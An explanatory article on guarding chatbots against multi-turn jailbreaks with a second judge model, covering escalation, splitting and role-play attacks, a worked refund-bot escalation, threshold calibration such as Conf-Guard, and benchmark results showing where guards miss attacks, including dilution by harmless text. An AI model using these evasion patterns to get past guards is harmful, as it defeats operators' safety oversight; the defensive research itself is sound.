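# Using a second model to judge whole conversations and stop multi-turn attacks: detection, delay and reliability

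## Multi-turn attacks, and where a judge sits in a conversation

A chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers a user's messages one at a time, and each answer depends on what came before it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests. Many operators also add a guardrail, which is software outside the model that checks incoming messages or outgoing replies and can block them. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), sorts them partly by how much text they examine at once, from single words through whole messages to the entire session.

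In a multi-turn attack, a user seeks forbidden content through a series of turns, most of which look harmless alone. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. These attacks exploit guardrails that examine one message at a time. One defence is to have a second model, the judge, check the conversation at every turn. The judge reads some or all of the dialogue so far and returns a verdict or a risk score. The model it protects is called the target model. A judge can be a general chat model given written instructions, or a guard model, which is trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

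Multi-turn attacks still work on current products. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns.

### Why a filter that reads single messages misses the attack

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service bot that can refund up to $50 on its own but must pass larger refunds to a supervisor. A customer wants $120 back and has no good claim to it. If the customer asks outright, the bot refuses. So the customer first asks how refunds work, and then whether supervisors ever make exceptions for late parcels. The bot says they do. The customer describes a late parcel and asks whether it sounds like such a case, and the bot agrees that it does. The customer then asks for a draft of the approval note a supervisor would write,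 and the bot writes one. In the fifth message, the customer writes, "Great, go ahead with that."

The fifth message is five words long and doesn't mention a refund, an amount or a supervisor. A filter that reads only that message misses the evidence in the four earlier turns that the bot is about to pay out $120 without approval.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) formally define this failure in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. A filter scores the risk of each turn from 0 to 1, using that turn alone, and blocks when the score reaches a threshold τ. The failure occurs when the session as a whole violates the policy, every single-turn score stays below τ, and a scoring function that also takes the earlier turns as input would reach its own threshold θ somewhere in the session. In the refund case, the single-turn scores might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 against a threshold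 of 0.5. Lowering τ to 0.3 would stop the attack at the fourth message, but it would also stop every honest customer who asks for a sample letter. Training the filter better doesn't solve this, because the same message can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another, and a filter that sees only the message has to give it the same score in both.

The third condition matters because it limits the definition to attacks that can be detected from the history. If the whole transcript looks innocent, even a judge that reads all of it will miss the attack. The history may also span several conversations. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reported on logs of real attackers who had divided their work across several sessions, and a judge that reads one session at a time cannot see the rest.

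### Three shapes of attack

The refund story is a case of gradual escalation. The user starts with something ordinary and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, building on the target model's own replies. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes Crescendo, an automated attack, in the same way. Gradual attacks can be short. When Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, ran Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model well behind today's best, the 149 successful conversations had a median of three user messages and a maximum of seven.

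Another kind of multi-turn attack is splitting, in which the user cuts a forbidden goal into parts and asks for each part separately. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it as a sequence of sub-requests that together accomplish a harmful goal, though no single one of them does. The shop's customer could ask for $40 because the lid is scratched, $40 because the parcel came late and $40 because the manual is missing. Each refund is within the bot's limit, but the total is not. This creates a problem for a judge that escalation does not, because an escalating conversation eventually reaches a reply that breaks the rule, while in splitting no single reply does. In the tasks used in the paper, the harmful goals had three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven.

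In the remaining type of attack, the user builds a fictional or professional frame around the request. The customer claims to train new staff, asks the bot to act out an approved refund for practice, and some turns later supplies a real order number. Mishra and colleagues describe a related pattern in which the user keeps presenting a restricted request as hypothetical or as research and rewards partial compliance, until the target model gradually moves from refusing to helping. These frames are hard to judge because honest users have them too. Novelists write about crimes and nurses ask about overdoses, and a judge often can't tell from the transcript whether the user is a nurse.

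Real attacks mix these patterns, and other writers classify them differently. Cisco sorts its test attacks into five categories: role play, misdirection, rewording after a refusal, splitting and reassembly, and incremental escalation.

### One turn of a guarded chat

With a judge in place, the operator's software holds the customer's fifth message while it assembles the judge's input: the shop's refund rules, the four earlier turns and the new message. The judge returns a risk score, say 0.8, and the software compares it with a threshold. If the score is too high, the target model never receives the message, and the customer gets a refusal or a transfer to a supervisor.

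The target model writes its reply if the score is low enough or if the operator has put no check at this point. A judge may then check the reply before the customer sees it. Guards that assess a reply together with the input that led to it are called exchange classifiers. Depending on the verdict, the software shows the reply or replaces it with a safe one. It then adds the turn to the history and repeats the process for the next message.

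An attack on such a system has to get past both the judge and the target model. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the target model produces harmful content. If the judge misses an attack but the target model refuses, the attack does no damage on that turn.

The operator also has to decide in advance whether the system lets a message through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed) when the judge returns no answer, for instance because of an outage or a timeout.

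### What the judge reads

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by its view (which part of the conversation it receives), its cadence (when it runs) and its scoring function. The view has four common settings.

Judging only the last message takes the least compute but has the weakness already described. A sliding window shows the judge the last few turns. This limits the compute but drops anything older, so a two-turn window would include the draft note and "go ahead" but not the earlier talk of supervisors. Full-history judging gives the judge the entire conversation at every turn. A stateful guard keeps a short running summary and updates it each turn instead of rereading the text. This saves compute in long conversations, but the guard depends on what the summary kept.

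Giving the judge the full history is the obvious choice, but the computation grows quickly with the length of the conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) considers a conversation of 24 messages with up to 256 tokens (word fragments) each, or up to 6,144 tokens in total. A standard language model compares every token with every other, so at that length it makes about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. If the judge also starts from scratch after every message, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 message-lengths over the whole conversation, compared with 24 for a filter that reads each message once. Operators can reduce the repeated work by storing intermediate results, but computation still grows with length, which is why windows and summaries exist.

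More text can also make a detector worse. Sheta and Masoudi tested one that looks for a characteristic pattern in the target model's gradients, the internal quantities that training uses to adjust a model. On real conversations, it separated attacks from harmless chats best when it scored each user message alone, and it got worse as the window grew to include more turns. They attribute this to harmless turns diluting a faint signal. The order reversed on a different target model, where the detector was close to useless at every setting. The finding may therefore be peculiar to this kind of detector, but it still means an operator can't assume that the longest window works best.

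The designer must also decide whether the judge gets the target model's replies or only the user's messages. Attackers escalate by building on the replies, so a judge that can't see them has to guess what "that" refers to in "go ahead with that". A second choice is whether to ask the judge if the conversation has a harmful goal or if the target model's latest reply is itself a harmful act. Pramod and colleagues compared these questions on attacks where the harmful instruction came from a tool, such as an email the model had opened, rather than from the user. Judges asked about content did little better than chance, while judges asked about the model's actions caught nearly all such attacks at a low rate of false alarms.

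### When it runs

Running the judge before the model replies avoids generating an answer that nobody should see. Sheta and Masoudi give a stronger reason for this placement: once harmful text exists, someone may already have seen, logged or copied it, and a model with access to tools may have done something irreversible. If the refund bot can issue payments directly, a check on its finished reply comes after it has sent the money. But an early judge can't use evidence that appears only in the reply.

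While the target model is replying, an operator can run the judge alongside it or use a very small classifier, called a probe, to read the model's internal activations. A probe requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its target model usually can't use one. Anthropic uses a cascade in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger, stronger judge that reads both sides of the conversation.

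A judge that runs after the model writes its reply has the most evidence, and the system can still withhold the text. Checks that must finish before the user sees anything are called blocking checks, and how much they add to the user's wait depends on where they are placed. A judge that reviews conversations later in the background adds no wait. It can't take back a reply, but it can lead to an account being suspended or alert the operator to a new kind of attack.

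The correct decision also depends on where the judge sits. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, hold that a judge that reads each new reply should stop the conversation just before the first harmful reply reaches the user, and that a judge that reads only prompts and earlier replies should stop it at the first malicious prompt, even if the target model would have refused that prompt.

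### What a verdict triggers

The simplest response is to refuse the current message. Zhang and colleagues end the whole conversation once the score crosses the threshold. Mishra and colleagues list milder responses, such as a warning, added friction, an audit log entry, or routing the rest of the session to a stricter policy. Anthropic runs versions of Claude as classifiers during conversations, can use their output to steer how the main model responds, and combines these automated systems with human review.

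A cautious reply is useful when the judge is unsure, since a mistaken one inconveniences an honest user much less than a mistakenly closed conversation would. It also suits risks that don't involve attackers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to recognise signs of distress that emerge over time, and ending the chat would be a poor response to distress. An operator can set two thresholds on the same score, a low one for caution and a high one for stopping. Human review is limited because reviewers can read only a small fraction of the traffic.

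### How to measure detection

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 conversations, 100 of them attacks. The counts are invented.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the judge flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.71. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless conversations that the defence blocks. If every flag leads to a block, it is 45 of 900, or 5%. Many papers call this rate the false positive rate.

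The attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden content, can't be calculated from the table alone. Suppose the target model refused 8 of the 20 attacks that the judge missed, and 5 of the judge's 80 flags came only after the forbidden reply was on the screen. Then 12 + 5 = 17 of the 100 attacks succeeded, a rate of 17%, although the judge missed 20%.

F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are. If the same judge is used on 100,000 conversations, 100 of them attacks, it still flags 80 attacks but also flags 4,995 harmless conversations. Precision falls to 1.6% and F1 to 0.03, while recall and the false refusal rate stay the same. Pramod and colleagues leave F1 out for this reason and report recall with the false positive rate held below 10%. Zhang and colleagues compare detectors by their attack success rate at a false refusal rate of 5%. Both limits are high for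 a busy product, where 5% means turning away one honest customer in twenty.

Plain recall also ignores timing. A judge that flags the refund conversation at "how do refunds work?" gets full credit, though it had no evidence yet and would presumably flag honest customers too. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark a harm window in each harmful conversation, from the target model's first harmful commitment to when it carries out the overall goal. They credit a judge only if its first flag falls inside this window, and otherwise count the flag as early or late.

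Figures from different papers often measure different things. Hu and colleagues point out that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user merely attempted one, and others only if the target model complied. Papers also differ in the unit they count. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reported multi-turn attack success rates from 7.89% to 88.30% across 15 commercial models, but it counted 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, so rates per conversation would differ. The unit also affects false alarm rates. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will wrongly interrupt about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations.

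## Theory: what a rule for halting a conversation can guarantee

A halting rule can end a chat once the judge's score crosses a threshold. A default threshold such as 0.5 isn't based on the share of attacks that get through. Conf-Guard, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, instead sets the threshold from recorded attacks. If new attacks resemble the recorded ones in a precise sense, the rule provably halts a new attack in time with probability at least γ, which the operator chooses (95%, for example). This guarantee holds for any judge, even a bad one, so it can't be very useful without a good judge.

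### The stopping time

Conf-Guard's scores run the opposite way from the risk scores used so far: a low score means danger. Let s(t) be the score of the conversation up to turn t, and λ the threshold. The software computes s(t) after the target model has written reply t but before the user sees it. If s(t) is at or below λ, the software withholds the reply and ends the chat. The user has then seen t − 1 replies, so the stopping time is

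τ = (the first t at which s(t) ≤ λ) − 1.

If the score never falls that low, τ is the full length of the conversation. The "− 1" is a one-turn delay that comes with judging replies. For example, the target model has to write a fifth reply before the judge can determine that the user should see only four.

Each recorded attack has a label τ*, the last turn at which halting is still in time. If the fifth reply is the first harmful one, τ* is 4. A halt at turn τ is in time if τ ≤ τ*.

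Suppose the refund attack gets the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the fifth reply approves the payout. With λ = 0.5, the score first crosses the threshold at turn 4, so τ = 3 and the chat ends one turn earlier than necessary. With λ = 0.2, τ = 4, which is just in time. With λ = 0.05, the score never crosses the threshold and the customer gets the money. The rule stops this attack in time at any threshold of 0.1 or more. We can call 0.1 the attack's critical score, meaning the lowest score up to and including the first harmful reply. Calibration uses only this score from the conversation.

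For a judge that runs before the target model replies, the labels mark the first malicious prompt instead.

### Calibrating by hand

Conf-Guard calibrates on n recorded attacks and picks the lowest threshold λ that halts at least (n + 1)γ of them in time. To find λ, the operator sorts the critical scores from low to high, rounds (n + 1)γ up to a whole number k, and uses the kth score as λ.

With nine attacks and γ = 0.8, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the critical scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.45. This threshold stops eight of the nine attacks and misses the one whose score never fell below 0.70 before the harm.

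For γ = 0.95 the requirement looks like this:

| Calibration attacks | (n + 1) × 0.95 | Must be halted in time | Misses allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 15.2 | 16 | impossible |
| 19 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 60 | 57.95 | 58 | 2 |
| 416 | 396.15 | 397 | 19 |

With 15 attacks, no finite threshold qualifies, so the formula returns infinity and the rule ends every conversation before the first reply. A finite threshold requires at least γ/(1 − γ) attacks, which is 19 for γ = 95% and 99 for γ = 99%.

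Zhang and colleagues tried calibration sets of 15, 30, 45 and 60 attacks and found that the guarantee held at every size. With 15 attacks, though, it holds automatically for any γ above 15/16 (about 0.94), because the rule then halts every conversation.

### Why the proof needs exchangeability

The theorem assumes that the calibration attacks and the new attack are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Attacks drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable.

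Sorting the critical scores of the 60 calibration attacks and one new attack gives a ranking with 61 places. Under exchangeability, the new attack is equally likely to take any of them. The rule halts it in time if it falls among the lowest 58, which has a probability of 58/61, or 95.1%. The formula uses n + 1 because the new attack also takes a place in the ranking. If new attackers are subtler than the recorded ones, the judge rates their conversations as safer for longer, and their attacks fall in the top three places more often than 3 times in 61.

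Only whole conversations have to be alike in this sense, so turns within a conversation can differ freely. Zhang and colleagues give the example of drawing attackers at random from a fixed pool and letting each adapt as the conversation goes on. An attacker who studies the deployed guard and returns with a new plan would violate this requirement, because no attacker in the calibration set did that.

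The operator also has to finalize the judge before using the calibration attacks. Rewriting the judge's instructions until it catches those 60 conversations would make their critical scores lower than those of new attacks.

The last condition is that raising the threshold λ must never turn a success into a failure. Conf-Guard meets this condition because a higher threshold can only end a conversation sooner. Its theorem is a special case of a result in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which *Conf-Gen* (2026) extended from sets of labels to other kinds of output, such as the turn at which to stop. *Conformal Risk Control* also gives a counterexample in which the condition fails and the error exceeds the target by an arbitrary amount. The condition rules out some attractive goals, such as placing the first flag inside Pramod and colleagues' harm window. Raising the threshold can move a flag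 from inside the window to before it, so the same calibration would give no guarantee for that goal.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 95% in the general theorem is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. An operator calibrates only once, so the rate for that calibration may be higher or lower than 95%.

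*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives a distribution that shows how far a single probe threshold's false-alarm rate can be from the average. The same calculation applies to missed attacks. If a threshold halts 58 of 60 independent attacks in time and no scores are tied, its true miss rate follows a Beta(3, 58) distribution, with a mean of 4.9%. But there is a 42% chance that the threshold misses more than 5% of attacks, and about a 5% chance that it misses more than 10%.

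*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares thresholds that control an error rate on average with thresholds that control it for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets. The second guarantee is stronger, and for a 5% error rate and δ = 5%, Gao puts its minimum at 59 calibration cases, compared with 19 for the average guarantee. With 60 attacks, the rule would have to halt all 60 in time, compared with 58 for the average guarantee. The stronger guarantee also requires the cases to be independent, not just exchangeable.

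More calibration data narrows the spread. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. In a synthetic example in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), the achieved rate stayed close to the average with 1,000 cases, but with 100 it varied too much for the average to be a useful guide. When Zhang and colleagues redrew their calibration sets 200 times at each size from 5 to 100, the spread narrowed and soon levelled off, which they take as a sign that a moderate number is enough. They had between 168 and 416 calibration attacks per dataset. An operator who can't risk an unlucky calibration set should probably use more attacks than that, or the stronger guarantee.

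### What a high γ costs

The theorem limits missed attacks but not false refusals. Calibration uses only attacks, and a rule that ends every chat immediately satisfies the theorem. For a given γ, the number of honest users whose chats are wrongly stopped depends entirely on how well the judge separates them from attackers.

Zhang and colleagues report the γ they reached while halting 5% of harmless conversations. When GPT-4.1 wrote the attacks and GPT-5 answered them, with instructions to comply at the end, γ ranged from 0.895 to 0.97 depending on which guard model produced the score. When human red-teamers wrote the attack prompts and a similarly instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, γ ranged from 0.185 to 0.55. All of these chat models are well behind the best of late 2026. The harmless conversations also differed, since a model wrote them in the first dataset and real users wrote them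 in the second, so human attackers may not account for the whole gap. Still, an operator who insisted on a γ of 0.95 against those human-written attacks would have halted far more than 5% of harmless conversations.

The target model's own refusals also count towards γ. If it refuses throughout an attack, there is no harmful reply to prevent, so the rule counts as in time whenever it halts the conversation, or even if it never does. With a target model that resists 40% of attacks unaided, the rule can meet any γ up to roughly 0.4 without halting any conversations. γ therefore measures the judge and the target model together, and an operator who switches to a more compliant target model has to recalibrate.

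An operator who cares more about honest users can instead calibrate the threshold on safe conversations, as Schirmer and colleagues do. This limits false alarms but leaves misses uncontrolled. Their method can also limit misses, but it counts an unsafe conversation as caught even if the alarm comes after the harm. Calibrating on both attacks and harmless chats shows whether the judge is good enough to meet targets for both kinds of error. On Conf-Guard's scale, the attacks give the lowest acceptable threshold and the harmless chats give the highest. If the lowest is above the highest, no single threshold meets both targets and the operator needs a better judge.

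### Attack types and repeated tries

A high average detection rate can hide a weakness against one type of attack. Suppose 90% of the calibration attacks escalate gradually and 10% split the goal into parts. A rule that halts all of the first type and half of the second halts 95% overall, but an attacker who notices the difference will use splitting every time. Gao makes the same point about false alarms, where a limit on the overall rate does not limit the rate for the worst-affected group. An operator can calibrate for each type separately, but then needs at least 19 attacks of each type for a 95% guarantee, and the type of an attack is unknown at run time.

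Attackers can also try again. If each try has a 5% chance of getting through and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real tries are not independent. Resending the same conversation gains nothing if the judge gives it the same score, but an attacker who learns from each halt may do better than 64%. Without any assumption about how the tries are related, the chance that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

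To keep the total risk over 20 independent tries at 5%, γ must be about 0.9974. That requires around 390 calibration attacks, all of which the rule must halt in time. Suspending accounts after a few halts requires less calibration data. With five tries and γ = 0.95, the total risk is 23%.

The operator could also calibrate on campaigns, each made up of everything one attacker tried, instead of on single conversations. Gao argues for choosing the unit before the threshold, since error rates per row of data don't determine error rates per task. A campaign's critical score would be the highest among its conversations, because the rule has to stop them all. The guarantee would cover the campaign as long as future attackers are about as persistent as the recorded ones.

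### When attackers change their methods

New attack methods appear all the time, which Zhang and colleagues name as a main limitation. They tested the effect of new attacks by calibrating on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and then attacking with the other three, including Crescendo. The guarantee held in most cases, but it failed, for example, when the score came from Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier built to screen prompts.

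This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the attacks in both the calibration and test sets, and the attacks were not designed to evade the guard. Elsewhere, calibrated thresholds have missed their target false alarm rates by more. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate on probes that monitored a small AI agent, but the rates on test data were 18.7% and 20.0%.

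One response is to detect when the assumption fails. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a test for whether a stream of attack prompts still comes from known sources, where a source is an attack method applied to a given target model. For each new prompt and each known source, the detector computes what share of that source's calibration prompts look at least as unusual as the new one. A tiny share is evidence that the prompt did not come from that source. The detector averages this evidence over the last ten prompts for each source and raises an alarm if even the best-fitting source fits badly three times in a row.

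The detector recognised 45.8% of unseen sources. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream recognised 64.8%, but it can retain old evidence after the attacker switches methods. When added to existing guards, either version escalated another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The detector needs access to the target model's internal representations. Because it misses about a third to a half of unseen sources, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that an old calibration still holds.

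### Combining several scores

The theorem holds for any score, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for better ones. They used an outlier score alongside a guard model's probability. The outlier score measures how far the latest reply lies from the five most similar replies in a collection of harmless ones. The simplest combination adds the two scores and calibrates the sum.

Another option is to calibrate each score separately and halt as soon as either rule would. This keeps the guarantee at γ, because one timely halt is enough. Halting only when both rules agree interrupts fewer honest users, but an attack gets through if either rule misses it. Two rules that each miss 5% of attacks could together miss 10%, so a 95% guarantee requires calibrating each at 97.5%, which raises the minimum number of calibration attacks from 19 to 39. Ranking every calibration attack under both scores and calibrating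 on the worse rank can be less conservative when the scores tend to agree.

The outlier score, alone or in combination, usually halted fewer harmless conversations than the guard model's probability did at the same γ. An operator can get this improvement with little effort, since harmless chats are much easier to collect than attacks.

### Do more elaborate rules do better?

A sequential hypothesis test uses the whole series of scores so far, whereas a fixed threshold considers each score separately. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates at each step how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If that ratio were exact, the chance of it ever reaching 1/α in a successful run would be at most α, so raising an alarm at 20 would produce false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they lasted. In practice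 the ratio is an estimate, and the method calibrates the cutoff on held-out runs.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this test with a single calibrated threshold and found the threshold competitive. On recorded red-teaming chats, where the guard model Llama Guard scored the conversation at each turn, all the methods kept false alarms within the limit. The calibrated sequential test caught the most attacks, but the plain threshold raised its alarms earlier. On another set of harmful exchanges, the threshold did better on both detection and speed. Detection depended more on the judge than on the rule. It came close to 100% with a classifier trained for the task and stayed below 80% with Llama Guard.

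Sadhuka and colleagues found the opposite in their own tests. On a question-answering task with a false alarm limit of 40%, their method caught 78% of failing runs, while a calibrated threshold caught only 36%. The threshold raised false alarms on 12% of good runs, far below the limit. Coarse scores may partly explain this. Their judge wrote its probabilities as text, and if it used only a few round numbers, no threshold could give a false alarm rate near 40%.

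The two groups' claims about speed are also hard to compare. Schirmer and colleagues measure delay only over the cases a method catches, so a method looks slower if it also catches difficult cases late. Their evidence is more relevant to chat, because *E-valuator*'s experiments cover agents and reasoning problems. That evidence supports starting with a calibrated threshold, but it does not support the view that earlier scores are useless.

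*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses earlier scores more simply, by keeping a running total called CUSUM. After each turn, the software adds the turn's risk minus the usual level for harmless chats, and resets the total to zero if it would go negative. Suppose four turns exceed the usual level by 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. A rule that waits for a single turn to exceed that level by 1.0 never fires, while a running total with a limit of 2.0 fires at the fourth turn.

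*SafeDream* raised its alarm on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the target model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, complied, and wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Guard models that read each turn separately on average raised theirs only after the model had complied. Yan and colleagues credit CUSUM with keeping false alarms down, but attribute most of the early warning to another component, which simulates how the chat might continue.

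An operator can use the running total and keep the guarantee. The total depends only on the conversation so far, so its negative can serve as the score in Conf-Guard, with the same calibration procedure.

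## Recorded conversations: does reading the whole history help a judge?

Researchers can check whether the whole history helps a judge by giving the same guard more or less of the same recorded conversation. In the two most direct comparisons, guards mostly did no better with the whole history, and some did much worse. History did help in other tests, as the refund attack suggests it should, because "go ahead with that" means nothing without the earlier turns. Whether it helps seems to depend partly on the guard's training.

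Recordings make the comparison fair, since every guard faces the same attack. But a recorded attacker can't react when a guard blocks a message, so these results are weak evidence of how well guards stop attackers who adapt.

### The Conf-Guard benchmark

Zhang and colleagues needed conversations with a label on every turn. They found no suitable dataset, so they built a benchmark around two language models, which they call the Attacker and the Responder.

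The Attacker plays the user. Its instructions are to obtain harmful content on a given topic within a set number of turns, using one of 13 known multi-turn strategies. It also labels each of its messages as malicious or harmless, since the early ones may only prepare for the harmful request. The Responder plays the target model and labels each of its own replies. By default, it refuses whatever the underlying model would refuse. In the high-compliance setting ("HC" in the dataset names), its instructions are to comply on the last turn of an attack, so that the guard has to stop the attack.

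The six datasets come in three pairs. In Gemini and Gemini-HC, Gemini 2.5 Flash attacks Gemini 2.5 Pro. In GPT and GPT-HC, GPT-4.1 attacks GPT-5. Models also wrote the harmless conversations in these four datasets. SA-WC and SA-WC-HC use attack prompts from human red-teamers and harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. The red-teamers' dataset contains no replies, so Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote new ones. A red-teamer's later messages therefore answer replies that aren't in the transcript, which may make the history less informative than in a real attack.

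Three people checked the machine's turn labels in a tenth of the attacks from the HC datasets. On average they agreed with 95.5% of the labels, and all three gave the same label on 90.4% of turns.

Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates at a 5% false refusal rate. An attack succeeds if at least one harmful reply reaches the user, so a guard that halts an attack too early still gets full credit. The table gives the rates for guards that check each reply before the user sees it.

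| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 1B, latest turn | Llama Guard 3 1B, with history | Nemotron 3.5, with history | WildGuard | HarmBench classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-HC | 47.6% | 73.1% | 51.0% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 21.2% |
| Gemini | 22.6% | 60.6% | 51.4% | 23.6% | 9.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-HC | 28.4% | 59.1% | 53.8% | 3.8% | 17.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT | 22.1% | 42.8% | 45.7% | 5.8% | 18.8% | 11.1% |
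| SA-WC-HC | 68.5% | 69.7% | 68.5% | 62.9% | 87.6% | 56.2% |
| SA-WC | 40.7% | 37.2% | 41.9% | 34.9% | 47.7% | 31.4% |

Only the two Llama Guard 3 columns isolate the effect of history. The guard missed 21 to 38 percentage points more of the machine-written attacks when it also read the earlier turns. Each of these test sets has 208 attacks, so chance can't explain gaps of that size. History also made the guard worse when it had to decide before the target model replied. On Gemini-HC, the share of attacks it then failed to halt by the first malicious prompt was 86.5% with history and 59.1% without.

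History made almost no difference on the human-written attacks. The gap is one conversation out of 89 on SA-WC-HC and three out of 86 on SA-WC, and the two gaps are in opposite directions. These sets are small, and each threshold depends on the roughly four harmless conversations that the guard is allowed to halt, so a real effect of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of harmless conversations. Sheta and Masoudi tested their gradient detector on one set of human-written attacks against two sets of harmless chats. They report the AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation (0.5 is guessing). It was 0.98 against model-written chats and 0.76 against real chats from WildChat. A threshold that flagged 9% of the model-written chats flagged 91% of the real ones. The low attack success rates on the four machine-written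 datasets are therefore probably optimistic for every guard in the table.

The measure also doesn't show why history made detection worse. A guard can let more attacks through at a fixed false refusal rate because history makes the attacks look safer or because it makes harmless chats look riskier, and either would raise the numbers in the table.

### The strongest guards and GPT-4.1

WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and the HarmBench classifier, all of which judged one turn at a time, did best on the machine-written attacks. This isn't good evidence against reading the whole history, because the three differ from Llama Guard 3 1B in other ways. For instance, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard have seven to eight times as many parameters. None of the three was reliable on the human-written attacks. The HarmBench classifier, which had the lowest rate of the three on Gemini, let through 87.6% of attacks on SA-WC-HC.

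Zhang and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 as a judge, with Llama Guard's list of 13 harm categories as its instructions. It returns a verdict rather than a score, so they couldn't set it to a 5% false refusal rate. On the four machine-written datasets, it halted no harmless conversations but let through 52.9% to 72.6% of attacks. On SA-WC and SA-WC-HC, it let through 20.9% and 28.1% of attacks but halted about 13% of harmless conversations. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 was therefore too lenient on the machine-written datasets and too strict on the other two.

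A calibrated combination of a guard's score and the outlier score did better than GPT-4.1 on all six datasets, at the same or a lower false refusal rate. On GPT-HC, it cut the attack success rate from 59.1% to 7.7% with no false refusals. However, GPT-4.1 is much weaker than the judges an operator could use today. The result is also little evidence on whether history helps a judge, because it is unclear whether GPT-4.1 saw the history. According to the paper, only Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron received earlier turns as context, but the prompt template for GPT-4.1 has a slot for the conversation history.

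### Whole conversation or last five turns

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares judging the full history with judging a sliding window of five turns. Both are alternatives to the paper's own detector, which keeps a running memory. The results are F1 scores on a benchmark of 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations.

| Judge | Whole conversation | Last five turns |
|---|---:|---:|
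| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.42 | 0.51 |

No judge gained from the extra text. The difference for Granite Guardian is small enough to be noise, but the difference for Llama Guard 4 is less likely to be. In conversations of five turns or fewer, a judge sees the same text in both settings. That covers at least half of the harmless conversations, whose median is four turns, while the attacks have a median of seven. Any effect of history comes from the longer conversations, so these averages understate it. The comparison does not include separate precision and recall for the whole conversation, so it is unclear whether the judges missed more attacks or raised more false alarms.

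A judge that reads only the last five turns may do well because it sees most of the evidence and what it misses is probably mostly preamble. *PsychoPass* (2026) ran Llama Guard 4 on six-turn conversations and then removed turns from the end. The guard's F1 fell from 0.31 with all six turns to 0.21 with the first five and 0.12 with the first four. With four turns, it ranked attacks against harmless chats no better than chance.

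### Dilution by harmless text

Albrethsen and colleagues attribute their result to harmless text diluting the signal, as Sheta and Masoudi did for their gradient detector. The *DeepContext* data can't confirm this explanation, because the conversations with more harmless text are also longer, and a guard trained on short inputs might fail on any long one.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of surrounding harmless text. They took short harmful texts from existing safety benchmarks and surrounded each with harmless Wikipedia passages, to a total of about 32,000 words. In a control condition, they repeated the harmful text until it reached the same length. If length were the problem, guards would fail equally in both conditions.

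With harmless filler, the guards' recall fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at 32,000. With repeated harmful text, it fell from 85% to 68%. Length therefore reduces recall somewhat, but dilution reduces it considerably more. The guards still recognised safe texts about as often as before, so the added errors came from missing harmful texts, not from failing at random.

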